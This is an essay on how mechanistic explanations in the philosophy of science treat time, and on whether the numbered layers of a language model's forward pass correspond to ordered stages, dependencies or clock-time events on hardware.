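# Temporal Organization in Mechanisms and the Depth of Neural Networks

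## What is being judged: the stages of a mechanism and the layers of a network

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. It produces text by predicting what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network gets from a piece of text to a prediction, and they often report their findings as a sequence of steps. For example, they may explain that a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" by first identifying the subject, then retrieving the fact, and then writing the answer.

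Philosophers of science call this kind of explanation mechanistic. According to the new mechanists, such an explanation shows how parts and their activities produce the thing being explained, in ordered stages from beginning to end. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes explanations of this kind as the ultimate goal of interpretability research. Readers can therefore judge the claim about Apple by a philosophical standard as well as an experimental one, and the word "then" matters a good deal under both.

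### The stages of a mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start or set-up to a finish or termination. Entities are the things in the mechanism, such as a molecule and the receptor it fits. Activities produce change, such as the binding of the molecule to the receptor. In a diagram that reads A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, so the explanation has a gap wherever the activity behind an arrow cannot be named.

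Their worked example is a channel in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Depolarization is a rise in that voltage, which happens when sodium-selective channels open and let sodium ions in. The set-up conditions include a wave of depolarization already spreading along the nerve fibre towards the channel, the difference in sodium concentration across the membrane, temperature, and acidity. They also include the structure of the channel protein, which has a corkscrew-shaped portion carrying evenly spaced positive charges and a charged hairpin turn.

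The intermediate activities begin when the spreading depolarization repels the positive charges in the corkscrew, which rotates and opens a pore. As a result, the protein bends and moves the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions then move through the pore into the cell. The termination condition is a higher sodium concentration inside the cell and a higher membrane voltage.

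Machamer and colleagues deliberately avoid the words "input" and "output" here. Most of the set-up, such as the corkscrew and the temperature, is not fed into the channel, yet without it one could not see what happens next. "Output" is also misleading because nothing comes out in this case. The end of the mechanism is a state that investigators single out, perhaps because it is the product they wanted to understand, or because it completes what they regard as a single process. Machamer and colleagues also concede that the steps of the example are more accurately one continuous process, which people divide into stages for convenience. The layers of a neural network, by contrast, are already numbered, but whether the numbering matches the stages of the explanation is an open question in each case.

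Later mechanists have mostly settled on a less demanding definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024) gives a minimal version, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for it. The definition no longer includes set-up, termination or regularity. Temporal organization, meaning the order, rate and duration of the activities, remains one form of organization alongside the spatial, causal and hierarchical forms. Mechanists disagree about how much of it an explanation needs. The entry also allows the same part to appear at several stages of one mechanism, doing the same thing or something different.

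### One forward pass

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The name "Pietro Mennea", for instance, can become the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each position in the text has its own vector, and all the vectors go through the same series of layers. One computation from the input through all the layers to the output is called a forward pass, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

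A network with more parameters (the learned numbers) does not always have more layers. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) lists three openly available models adapted for Japanese. One has about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Another has about 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. The largest has about 21 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.6 billion for any one token, but only 24 layers.

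Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: at each position it computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, and takes in a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it finds there. Later positions are off limits. Several attention heads do this in parallel within each layer, each with its own weights. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ* is

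$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP. In the standard arrangement the MLP works on the vector after attention has added to it. In a model called GPT-J both start from the same vector, so even a single layer need not contain the same number of successive steps in every network.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. ("Transformer" is the name of the whole design.) At any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can use a result from layer 2 whether or not the layers in between have done anything with it. Comparing the network to an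 assembly line can therefore mislead, because each worker on an assembly line gets only what the previous one passes on.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The forward pass ends with this output distribution.

The claim about Apple is based on work by Geva and colleagues, who studied about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They found three steps. First, in the early layers, mostly through the MLPs, the vector at the subject's last token ("Music" in the example) comes to encode many things related to the subject. For "Iron Man", the late-layer vector in GPT-2 pointed to tokens such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation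 ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Then attention heads in the upper layers use this information to bring the matching attribute from the subject's vector to the last position.

The main evidence came from blocking attention. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject tokens across a window of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the effect occurred at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does, a detail that "first identifies the subject, then retrieves the fact" leaves out. The extraction step appeared in roughly 70% of the predictions.

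Other researchers have described recall as a less sequential process. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found some heads that attend mainly to the subject and others that attend mainly to the relation. Each promotes a range of candidate answers, and the sum of their contributions produces the answer. For facts tied to a particular year, *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports parallel streams that converge in the middle layers. Other papers still describe stages, though. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places the assembly of words from their tokens in the first 6 to 30% of the layers, across twelve models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of Anthropic's Claude models into an early band with mostly unreadable contents, a middle range holding abstract concepts and a few final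 layers tied to the next token.

The mechanists' vocabulary fits a forward pass fairly well. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies it to an image classifier: the set-up conditions include putting the parameters in place, the layers carry out the intermediate activities, and the softmax probabilities mark the termination condition. For a language model, the set-up would include the prompt, the learned weights and the wiring of the layers, much as the channel's set-up includes the corkscrew. Rabiza adds that the approach typically leaves out how the program runs on hardware. Such an explanation can give the order of operations without specifying when any of them happened.

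### One token after another

A forward pass yields probabilities for one next token, but an answer usually needs more than one token. In autoregressive generation, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, and repeats these steps until the text ends. The weights stay the same throughout.

Adding a new token doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions, so recomputing them would be wasteful. At each attention sublayer, later positions need only two things from each earlier one: a key, which helps determine how much attention the earlier position receives, and a value, the content it passes on. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values in a key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of the technique, divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the model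 processes the prompt, with many positions going through the layers together. During decode, it processes one token per step, reading all the stored keys and values and adding one new entry per layer. In a typical 80-layer model with about 70 billion parameters, the cache takes about 320 kibibytes per token, or 40 gibibytes for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

Each new token's vector starts again at the first layer, containing only the token's own identity, and regains access to the past one layer at a time. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes how odd this looks. The heavily processed results from earlier positions are already in memory, but the early layers of the new pass can read only what the same early layers produced at those positions.

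### Three meanings of "then"

Public accounts of this research use "then" for different relations, sometimes on the same page. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a Claude model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first represents that Dallas is in Texas and then, meaning in later layers, connects this to Austin being the capital of Texas. The technical paper behind that summary, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), specifies that these steps occur during the forward pass, not in reasoning that the model writes out, and notes that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut. The summary also says that before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model has "rabbit" available as an ending, and then writes a line that ends with it. This second "then" covers a series of tokens,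 each with its own forward pass.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is more careful in one place. When researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, they could read "nine" in its internal activity and then, "at later layers", "seven". Naming the layers makes it clear that the sequence is not two words of output, though the paper still gives no times.

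The remaining sense is clock time, which can differ from the other two. As nostalgebraist explains, if the text "Fido is a" is already complete, one can run every layer for "Fido", then every layer for "is", then every layer for "a". Or one can run the first layer for all three words at once, then the second layer for all three, and so on. The results are the same, but the last layer at "Fido" runs before the first layer at "is" on the first schedule and long after it on the second. At any single position, layer one precedes layer two on both schedules. The second schedule is unavailable for text the model has yet to generate, since the next token does not exist until the current pass is over.

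The description "first identifies the subject, then retrieves the fact, then writes the answer" therefore changes its meaning halfway. The step from subject to fact goes up through the layers and also across positions, from "Music" to "by". The step from fact to answer ends outside the network, because software selects the token. If the answer takes several tokens, retrieving and writing also overlap. No single layer marks where retrieval stops and writing starts. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) traced the layer at which an answer first becomes readable in the model's intermediate vectors. Single-token answers appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, whereas the first token of a longer answer appeared only at layer 25 in both. Early-layer predictions matched the model's final choice much more often for the later tokens of those longer answers than for the first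 token.

### What has to be settled

Judging a claim of this kind takes several decisions, best made in the following order because a mistake in an early one undermines the later ones.

1. Set the standard: how much must a mechanistic explanation say about time, and would an order without rates or durations be enough?
2. Draw the dependencies. Some computations need the results of others before they can start, and some do not; this dependency order is what one then compares with clock time.
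3. Test the order. A numbered series of layers may or may not be a series of stages, and interventions that disturb the sequence can help to tell.
4. Find the stopping condition, whether that is a fixed last layer or some rule that looks at the result.
5. Count the serial steps, meaning those that must happen one after another, including any that the model gains by writing out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought).
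6. Decide what one run is. If it is a single forward pass, the termination condition is a probability distribution; if it is the whole answer, the same layers act again for every token, and the mechanism has a different beginning and end.

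## Setting the standard: what a mechanistic explanation must say about time

The statement that a model "first identifies the subject, then retrieves the fact" gives the order of the two steps but not their duration or rate. Whether this omission is a defect depends on how much a mechanistic explanation must specify about time, and mechanists have given more than one answer since 2000.

### Order, rate and duration

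The founding definition of a mechanism comes with the strictest stated requirements about time. Machamer and colleagues write that the activities in a mechanism "must have a temporal order, rate, and duration". They also list rate and duration among the features that distinguish activities, along with the energy an activity needs and the kinds of entity that engage in it.

Their rule against gaps between stages, which they call productive continuity, also means that listing a system's states in the right order is not enough. Suppose a researcher can read a subject off the vectors at layer 10 of a language model and an attribute of that subject off the vectors at layer 20. The researcher still has to show what turned the first state into the second.

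The stages need not form a line, since Machamer and colleagues allow forks, joins and cycles. The attention heads of a single layer are an example of a fork followed by a join, because they all work from the same vector and add their results back to it. Two heads in the same layer can both be indispensable without either coming before the other.

Choosing where a mechanism begins involves some idealization. Its set-up conditions usually result from earlier processes, but scientists treat them as a static time slice. For example, a trained network's weights result from a long training process, but an explanation of one forward pass takes them as given. Stage boundaries can be just as artificial. When people divide a continuous process into stages for convenience, as with the sodium channel, the duration of each stage depends partly on where they place the boundaries.

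Machamer and colleagues may not have meant that an explanation must report rate and duration. Their sentence about these concerns the activities themselves, and anything that happens in a cell takes some time whether or not anyone reports it. Their own worked example gives voltages but no times. It comes closest in a diagram borrowed from a textbook, whose caption separates the long-term steps of making and transporting molecules from the more rapid steps of signalling. They also accept deliberately abbreviated descriptions, which they call mechanism schemata, such as James Watson's diagram of the central dogma of molecular biology, in which DNA leads to RNA and RNA to protein. For some retroviruses the schema is RNA, DNA, RNA, protein. Neither version contains a rate, yet a schema of this sort explains a particular case once someone fills in the particulars.

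So the sensible reading is probably that every mechanism has rates and durations, but an explanation may leave them out when they don't matter. It is harder to say when they do matter.

### When the rates decide the outcome

William Bechtel, another of the new mechanists, objects in *Understanding endogenously active mechanisms* (2012) that the 2000 definition suits only mechanisms that are sequential and reactive. In such a mechanism, each operation passes its product to the next, as on an assembly line, and nothing happens until an input arrives. A "basic" explanation is then sufficient: one lists the parts, says what each does, and runs through the sequence in one's head. But in many organisms, later operations feed back on earlier ones, and the mechanism stays active without input. Bechtel's examples of this endogenous activity include heart muscle contractions and mind wandering.

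The main example is the body clock of the fruit fly. Circadian rhythms have a period of about 24 hours. Light and temperature can adjust them, but they continue without these cues. In 1971 Konopka and Benzer identified a gene, *period* or *per*, in which mutations made the flies' daily rhythm too short or too long, or eliminated it. Later measurements showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, both rise and fall over the day, with the RNA peaking several hours before the protein. In 1990 Hardin and colleagues proposed a feedback loop to explain this. The cell transcribes *per* into messenger RNA in the nucleus, then moves the RNA into the cytoplasm and translates it into PER. The protein returns to the nucleus and inhibits transcription of *per*. As PER breaks down, transcription can increase again.

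This proposal has parts, activities, locations and an order, and it still doesn't settle whether the clock ticks. A loop of this shape might oscillate. It might also drift to a level where production and breakdown balance, and stay there. Rehearsing the steps mentally gives no way to tell. In 1995 Goldbeter therefore wrote five differential equations for the loop. The first gives the rate at which the concentration *M* of *per* messenger RNA changes:

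$$\frac{dM}{dt} = v_s\,\frac{K_I^{\,n}}{K_I^{\,n} + P_N^{\,n}} \;-\; v_m\,\frac{M}{K_m + M}$$

The term before the minus sign is production. Its maximum rate is *v<sub>s</sub>*, and *P<sub>N</sub>* is the concentration of PER in the nucleus. When the nucleus contains no PER, the fraction equals one and production runs at its maximum rate. Production falls to half that rate when *P<sub>N</sub>* reaches the threshold *K<sub>I</sub>*, and keeps falling as *P<sub>N</sub>* rises further. The exponent *n* reflects how many molecules must cooperate to inhibit the gene, and a larger *n* makes production fall more steeply around *K<sub>I</sub>*. The term after the minus sign is breakdown. Its maximum rate is *v<sub>m</sub>*, and *K<sub>m</sub>* is the concentration at which it runs at half that rate.

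With biologically plausible values, Goldbeter's equations produced a limit cycle. On a plot of RNA concentration against protein concentration, the system's state approaches a closed loop, keeps circling it, and returns to it after a disturbance. Leloup and Goldbeter later varied the breakdown rates of PER and a partner protein in a larger model, and some values gave behaviour that matched known sleep disorders. The parts and their interactions stayed the same, so the rates alone changed the behaviour.

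Bechtel calls the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation. It includes the parts, their operations and their spatial organization, together with the pattern in which their properties change over time. The mathematics doesn't replace the biology here, because each term of the equation above corresponds to an operation that biologists had already identified. (Researchers have written differential equations for the layers of neural networks too, with depth in the place of time.)

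The objection is slightly unfair to the 2000 definition, which does allow cycles. But a clock never reaches a termination condition, and any moment of the day chosen as its start would be arbitrary. Bechtel adds that the core of the clock regulates its own inputs and that its apparent outputs act back on it, so inputs and outputs can't be neatly separated either.

Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, later judged even this to be a small step, because the parts and their connections stay fixed and only quantities change. In the cyanobacterial clock, the connections change as well. The clock has three core proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. KaiA first binds to KaiC and helps it take on phosphate groups. When KaiB binds to KaiC, KaiA moves to KaiB, and KaiC begins to lose its phosphates. Researchers often need separate diagrams for different times in the cycle. Levy and Bechtel also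 return to the nerve impulse, a favourite of the early mechanists and the phenomenon from which Machamer and colleagues drew an example without times. Whether a nerve cell fires depends on how and when its ion concentrations change, as well as on the structure of its channels.

A forward pass through a standard language model is about as sequential and reactive as a mechanism can be. The weights do nothing until an input arrives, the pass stops at the last layer, and no layer sends output back to an earlier one during the pass. How much each attention head takes from each earlier position depends on the text, so the effective connections differ between inputs, but the order of the layers doesn't change. A description that runs from set-up to termination therefore still mostly applies to a single pass, despite Bechtel's objection. The objection is stronger when the description covers text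 generation, where each new token goes back in as input, and stronger still when someone extends the description to a brain.

### A definition without a beginning or an end

The fruit fly's clock easily fits the "minimal mechanism" definition, which Stuart Glennan and others proposed and most mechanists now share, because that definition leaves out the start and the finish. It requires only parts organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons for several other omissions. The definition leaves out regularity to include mechanisms that work only once, and function to include mechanisms that serve no end. The entry gives no comparable reason for dropping the start and the finish, and readers will notice that omission only if they compare the two definitions.

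But the definition settles very little. According to the entry, one can read terms such as "responsible for" loosely or strictly, depending on one's purposes. A mechanism may be responsible for a phenomenon by producing it, so that the phenomenon comes at the end of a causal history, or by underlying it, as the parts of a heart underlie its pumping.

Mechanists draw these relations in different ways. The familiar diagram puts the behaviour of the whole system at the top and the interacting parts below it, and no direction on the page represents time. A more recent diagram, adapted from Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), shows the mechanism as a process extended in time between inputs and outputs, two terms that Machamer and colleagues had carefully avoided. The entry treats the two diagrams as interchangeable, which is risky for claims about neural networks. The claim that an attention head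 is part of the mechanism for recalling facts needs only the diagram of parts, but the claim that one head acts before another needs the process diagram and evidence about order. Drawing a network's layers from left to right produces something that looks like a timeline even without that evidence.

According to the entry, a mechanism includes only what is relevant to the phenomenon. This rule is stated for a mechanism's boundaries, but it is also useful for deciding what to say about time. By the same rule, an explanation should report an order, a rate or a duration when the phenomenon would have come out differently without it. This would explain why the schema for making proteins can omit rates, which an explanation of a daily rhythm must include.

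### Is order alone a kind of time?

Cognitive scientists argued over a closely related matter before philosophers applied mechanisms to language models. One camp modelled thinking as manipulating symbols by rules, in discrete steps. Their opponents, the dynamicists, modelled it as continuous change in numerical quantities, usually with differential equations. Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, examines what he calls the dynamicists' argument from time. Its best-known proponents, van Gelder and Port, wrote in 1995 that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time", and concluded that models that specify only the order of steps are incomplete.

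The clearest target is the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It passes through its states in a definite order, but it makes no sense to ask how long it spent in state 209 or what it was doing between times 54 and 55. As Weiskopf puts it, "Turing Machine time is just order." The equations of a forward pass also specify only order. They define a vector after layer 14 and another after layer 15 without assigning a time to either.

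In 1984, Pylyshyn had already defended leaving duration out. A process such as dividing 256 by 16 could run in neurons or in silicon, at very different speeds, and still be the same process. Each occurrence takes a certain time, but on Pylyshyn's view the duration belongs to the physical system that carries out the process, just as its chemistry does, even if every possible system would take the same time. He used reaction times as evidence for choosing between models, but did not treat duration as part of the model chosen. If two procedures give the same answers and one takes more computation, the time people need may show which one they are following, provided that time grows roughly in line with complexity.

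Weiskopf finds two claims in van Gelder and Port's premise. The more ambitious one is that a thinking system is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant, so a model with discrete steps misses infinitely many of them. Van Gelder and Port infer this from the fact that cognition is a physical process. Weiskopf replies that even if every cognitive state is identical with some physical state, not every physical change has to be a cognitive change. A neurotransmitter can drift a minute distance across a synapse while the thought stays the same. Insisting on a continuum of cognitive states assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Van Gelder and Port also appeal to tennis, where the player has to respond to a continuously changing scene. But a player only has to distinguish positions well enough to return the ball, and nerve cells send their signals over long distances as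 all-or-nothing pulses.

Weiskopf accepts the more modest claim that speed affects how well a system performs, since a listener who parses one sentence too slowly will miss the next. But he denies that what matters to the listener must also matter to a theorist sorting the listener's mental states into types. Theorists who want to predict timing can add a duration for each basic operation to a symbolic model. Dynamicists object that these durations could be chosen to fit any data. Weiskopf answers that other tasks involving the same operations would constrain the choice, and that neurophysiology could too. He also points to Decision Field Theory, a dynamical model that van Gelder had held up as an exemplar. Its parameter *h*, the time needed to process one pair of anticipated consequences, was also set by fitting the data.

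The reply to the ambitious claim is convincing, and it also applies to neural networks. The voltages on a chip pass through many intermediate values during a single matrix multiplication, but an account of how the model recalls a fact does not need to include them.

The reply to the modest claim is less general. It works when the phenomenon to be explained is a correct quotient, but not when the phenomenon is itself a matter of timing. Without the rates, nothing in Goldbeter's equations could account for a 24-hour day. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which phenomenon is being explained. Interpretability researchers usually want to know why a model gives "Apple" a high probability, and that probability will be the same if the chip runs at half speed. Explaining why the answer took four seconds, however, requires durations.

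Order is one component of temporal organization, and a forward pass has it. The dispute does not show that order is unimportant, but van Gelder and Port can fairly insist that nobody treat it as if it specified durations.

### What philosophers ask of a network's stages

Philosophers who describe neural networks as mechanisms mostly follow Pylyshyn's practice, though they seldom argue for it. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) propose to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out how their components are organized to produce their behavior. Their case study is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Olah's team sorted the neurons into families by what they respond to, then traced the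 connections back to the input. One of the researchers also built an artificial version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

The resulting description is a sequence in which Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, turn into rough lines. These build lines and early curves, which "finally" combine into curves. The description does well by the standard of productive continuity, since researchers can point to the weights behind each step. "Finally" means "in the last of these layers". The account contains no durations, and it is hard to see what they would add.

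Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, place mechanistic interpretability at the level of algorithms, where an explanation traces the flow of information and the sequence of operations on it but leaves out engineering details. They also give a reason to think that order is not enough for an explanation. One could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous function, with every transformation in the correct order, but that description alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in any particular context.

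Rabiza is unusual in mentioning rate and duration. His summary of the 2000 definition includes both, but he keeps only order when he applies the definition to an image classifier. He considers the objection that a strict mechanist would demand a complete explanation, which a mathematically specified network cannot provide because it has no physical details. He calls such explanations "mechanism sketches", which omit structural details on purpose because the same computation could run on mechanical, electronic or magnetic parts. A footnote lists exceptions where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model on a smartphone, or image recognition on inadequate hardware in a self-driving car. The car is a good counterpart to Weiskopf's slow listener, because if it recognizes a pedestrian correctly but too late, the explanation of the accident has to include how long recognition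 took.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that a network has no single correct decomposition into parts, and that the choice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. The paper doesn't discuss the timing of mechanisms, but if this is right, the number of stages also depends on the decomposition. Two steps may overlap when described in terms of groups of layers, but occur one after the other when described in terms of individual heads. A claim that one step precedes another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the units.

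Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want the stages of an explanation to match the layers of the model. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts for each layer, *s<sub>i</sub>*, closely match the model's actual activations at that layer, *x<sub>i</sub>*, over a given set of data. An explanation that predicts every output correctly but through different intermediate steps doesn't qualify. They also ask for a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps, which is the same requirement as productive continuity. They want to explain the probability distribution over one next token, and they set aside the larger software system that turns such distributions into text.

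This is the strictest of the five about order, but it uses the layer number wherever a biological explanation would use a time. If two neighbouring layers could be swapped without affecting the output, a faithful explanation would still have to list them in their numbered order, because each activation is located at a numbered layer. Matching the numbering therefore cannot establish that the order matters.

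### Three questions for any claimed stage

When someone says that stage A of a network comes before stage B, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Must A come before B?** It must if B uses A's result. The wiring shows whether B could use it, and an intervention on A, followed by a look at B, shows whether it does.
2. **Does A run before B?** This concerns clock time, and the answer comes from the schedule on which a particular machine or brain carried out the operations.
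3. **Does the timing of A make a difference to the result?** To find out, one keeps the order fixed, speeds A up or slows it down, and checks whether the phenomenon changes.

If B needs A's result, A has to run before B on any machine that computes the result correctly. But A may also run first when B doesn't need its result. For example, the last layer at "Fido" may run before the first layer at "is". In a loop such as the fly's clock, the order has to be specified for a particular round. The messenger RNA comes before the protein, which comes before the next fall in the RNA. Timing can also determine the clock's result when the order is fixed. In a forward pass, timing usually doesn't determine the result unless the phenomenon includes a deadline.

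The claim about Apple does reasonably well on these questions. The attention heads in the upper layers can copy an attribute from the subject's vector only if earlier layers have put it there, so the "then" between these steps describes a dependency that holds at any speed. But the model builds up the subject's attributes at one position in the text and gathers information about the relation at another. Nothing in Geva and colleagues' account requires either process to come before the other, so a "then" between them would be a mistake.

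## Drawing the dependency order of a forward pass and comparing it with clock time

A grid with arrows can show which steps of a forward pass have to wait for others. The tokens of a text form a row, with the layers stacked above them, and each cell stands for the vector at one position after one layer. An arrow runs into each cell from every cell whose contents it uses. In a standard language model, the cell for layer *ℓ* at position *t* receives arrows from the cells in layer *ℓ* − 1 at position *t* and every earlier position. No arrow points down to an earlier layer, left to an earlier token, or sideways within a layer.

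### Three layers and four tokens

Suppose the network has three layers and the text has four tokens, all available from the start, so the grid has 12 cells. The table shows two orders in which a machine could fill them. Rounds refer to a layer-by-layer schedule, and steps refer to a token-by-token schedule.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | round 3, step 3 | round 3, step 6 | round 3, step 9 | round 3, step 12 |
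| Layer 2 | round 2, step 2 | round 2, step 5 | round 2, step 8 | round 2, step 11 |
| Layer 1 | round 1, step 1 | round 1, step 4 | round 1, step 7 | round 1, step 10 |

The machine finishes in 3 rounds if it works layer by layer, filling a whole row at once. It takes 12 rounds if it works token by token, filling each column one cell at a time before starting the next. Each cell has the same inputs either way, so it gets the same value, apart from tiny rounding differences on real chips. A diagonal schedule, in which each token starts one round after the token before it, also works and takes 6 rounds.

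Every arrow climbs exactly one layer, so the longest path through the grid contains 3 layer computations. A text of 4,000 tokens would fill 12,000 cells without making that path any longer. (Generating new tokens does lengthen it, and a later section counts the steps this adds.)

The 12 cells make 66 pairs, and a chain of arrows connects only 30 of them. In the other 36 pairs, neither cell depends on the other, and in half of those the two cells are in different layers. Layer 3 at token 1 and layer 1 at token 2 are one such pair, like the last layer at "Fido" and the first layer at "is" in the earlier example. "Layer 3 comes after layer 1" is therefore incomplete without the token positions. An explanation of how the model predicts the fifth token can leave out the top cells at tokens 1 to 3, because no arrow leads from them to the final vector.

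Information can take several routes through the grid. Suppose it has to move two positions to the right and has three attention layers in which to do so. One layer can make the whole move, which gives three routes, or two of the layers can move it one position each, which gives three more. In general, the number of ways to share a shift of *m* positions among *n* layers is

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n-1}$$

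For a shift of 10 positions in a 32-layer model, the formula gives more than a billion routes. The wiring permits all of them, but a trained network may rely on very few. The formula also shows that moving information farther through the text doesn't require more layers, since a single attention layer can move it across two positions or two thousand.

### Events without a common clock

Computer scientists met this kind of order when they connected separate machines whose clocks disagreed. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a relation called "happened before". Event *a* happened before event *b* if both belong to the same process and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*. The relation is a partial order because two events have no order when no chain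 connects them in either direction.

A forward pass fits this definition well. Each position acts as a process, the layers at that position are its successive events, and the keys and values it makes available to later positions are its messages. Lamport also introduced logical clocks, which number events so that the numbers rise along every chain. The mathematics magazine Plus explains that these clocks only count and do not keep real time.

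The layer number is a logical clock in this sense, and so are the step numbers from 1 to 12 in the table. But a lower number does not show that one event happened before another. For example, layer 1 at token 4 has a lower number than layer 2 at token 1, but neither uses the other's result.

In online discussions of language models, some people describe the transformer as a causal graph that, like spacetime in physics, can be cut into time slices in many ways. A slicing is admissible if everything a cell depends on lies in an earlier slice. Rows, diagonals and single cells all qualify. The comparison describes the graph accurately, but it doesn't support some people's inference that a model experiences time much as humans do, because the formulas in a spreadsheet also form a causal graph with many admissible slicings.

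### What machines do with the graph

The graph contains no durations, which depend on the hardware. This is usually a graphics processor (GPU), which normally carries out a pass as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one or a few operations. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, calculates the timing for a 16-layer Llama model on Nvidia's H100 chip. Reading the model's 2.48 gigabytes of weights at 3.35 terabytes per second takes 0.74 milliseconds, which allows about 1,350 passes per second. With seven kernels per layer and a 5-microsecond stall for each, a pass takes another 0.56 milliseconds that no arrow in the graph represents. The total is then 1.3 milliseconds per pass, or about 770 passes per second.

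Measurements show similar losses. According to Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), popular serving programs used only about half of the chip's memory bandwidth on this task. Cohere (2026) reports that the H100's memory would allow about 470 tokens per second for a model that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, but the serving program vLLM produced 185.

One remedy is to fuse the whole pass into a single "megakernel", so that operations overlap in clock time. *MPK* (2025), a compiler that does this automatically, lets the chip fetch data for the next operation while the current one is running. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) describes a finer overlap between tiles, the small pieces into which software cuts an operation. A tile can start once the tiles it reads are ready, so the dependency order still holds between tiles, but a later operation can start before the earlier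 one has finished.

*Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (Jiang, Cyr and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to divide a model among several chips. Pipelining puts different layers on different chips and streams small batches of data through them, so the chip with the early layers may be working on a later batch than the chip with the late layers. Some engineers pipeline along a single text, using the diagonal schedule from the grid example. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips have to combine their partial results before the next block can start.

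Unlike these methods, some speedups change the graph. *Ladder-residual* (2025) feeds each block the vector from one block further back, so the block can run while the chips are still combining the previous block's results. This raised the throughput of Llama-3 70B by up to 29%. Because each block skips its immediate predecessor, the longest chain of blocks is about half as long, and the network computes a different function.

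In each GPT-J layer, the attention and MLP sublayers start from the same vector, which also shortens the chain of dependent steps. GPT-J's 28 layers form a chain of 28 sublayer steps, while the 48 layers of GPT-2 form a chain of 96. This kind of speedup changes the mechanism, so a stage-by-stage explanation of the original network may not apply to the faster one.

### Computing all the layers together

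According to *information flow in transformers*, training can run in parallel across positions, but the layers remain sequential: "You can't parallelize those." This holds for every schedule described so far because they all follow the dependency arrows. Some numerical methods avoid this constraint by starting with guesses.

*Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (Song, Meng and colleagues, 2020) treats a chain of steps as a set of equations and solves them together. The simplest method in the paper, Jacobi iteration, starts with a guess for every value in the chain and repeatedly recomputes all of them at once from the previous round's values. In a chain of three steps that starts from 4, where each step halves the number and adds 1, the correct values are 3, 2.5 and 2.25. If all three guesses are 0, the first round gives 3, 1 and 1. The second gives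 3, 2.5 and 1.5, and the third gives the correct values.

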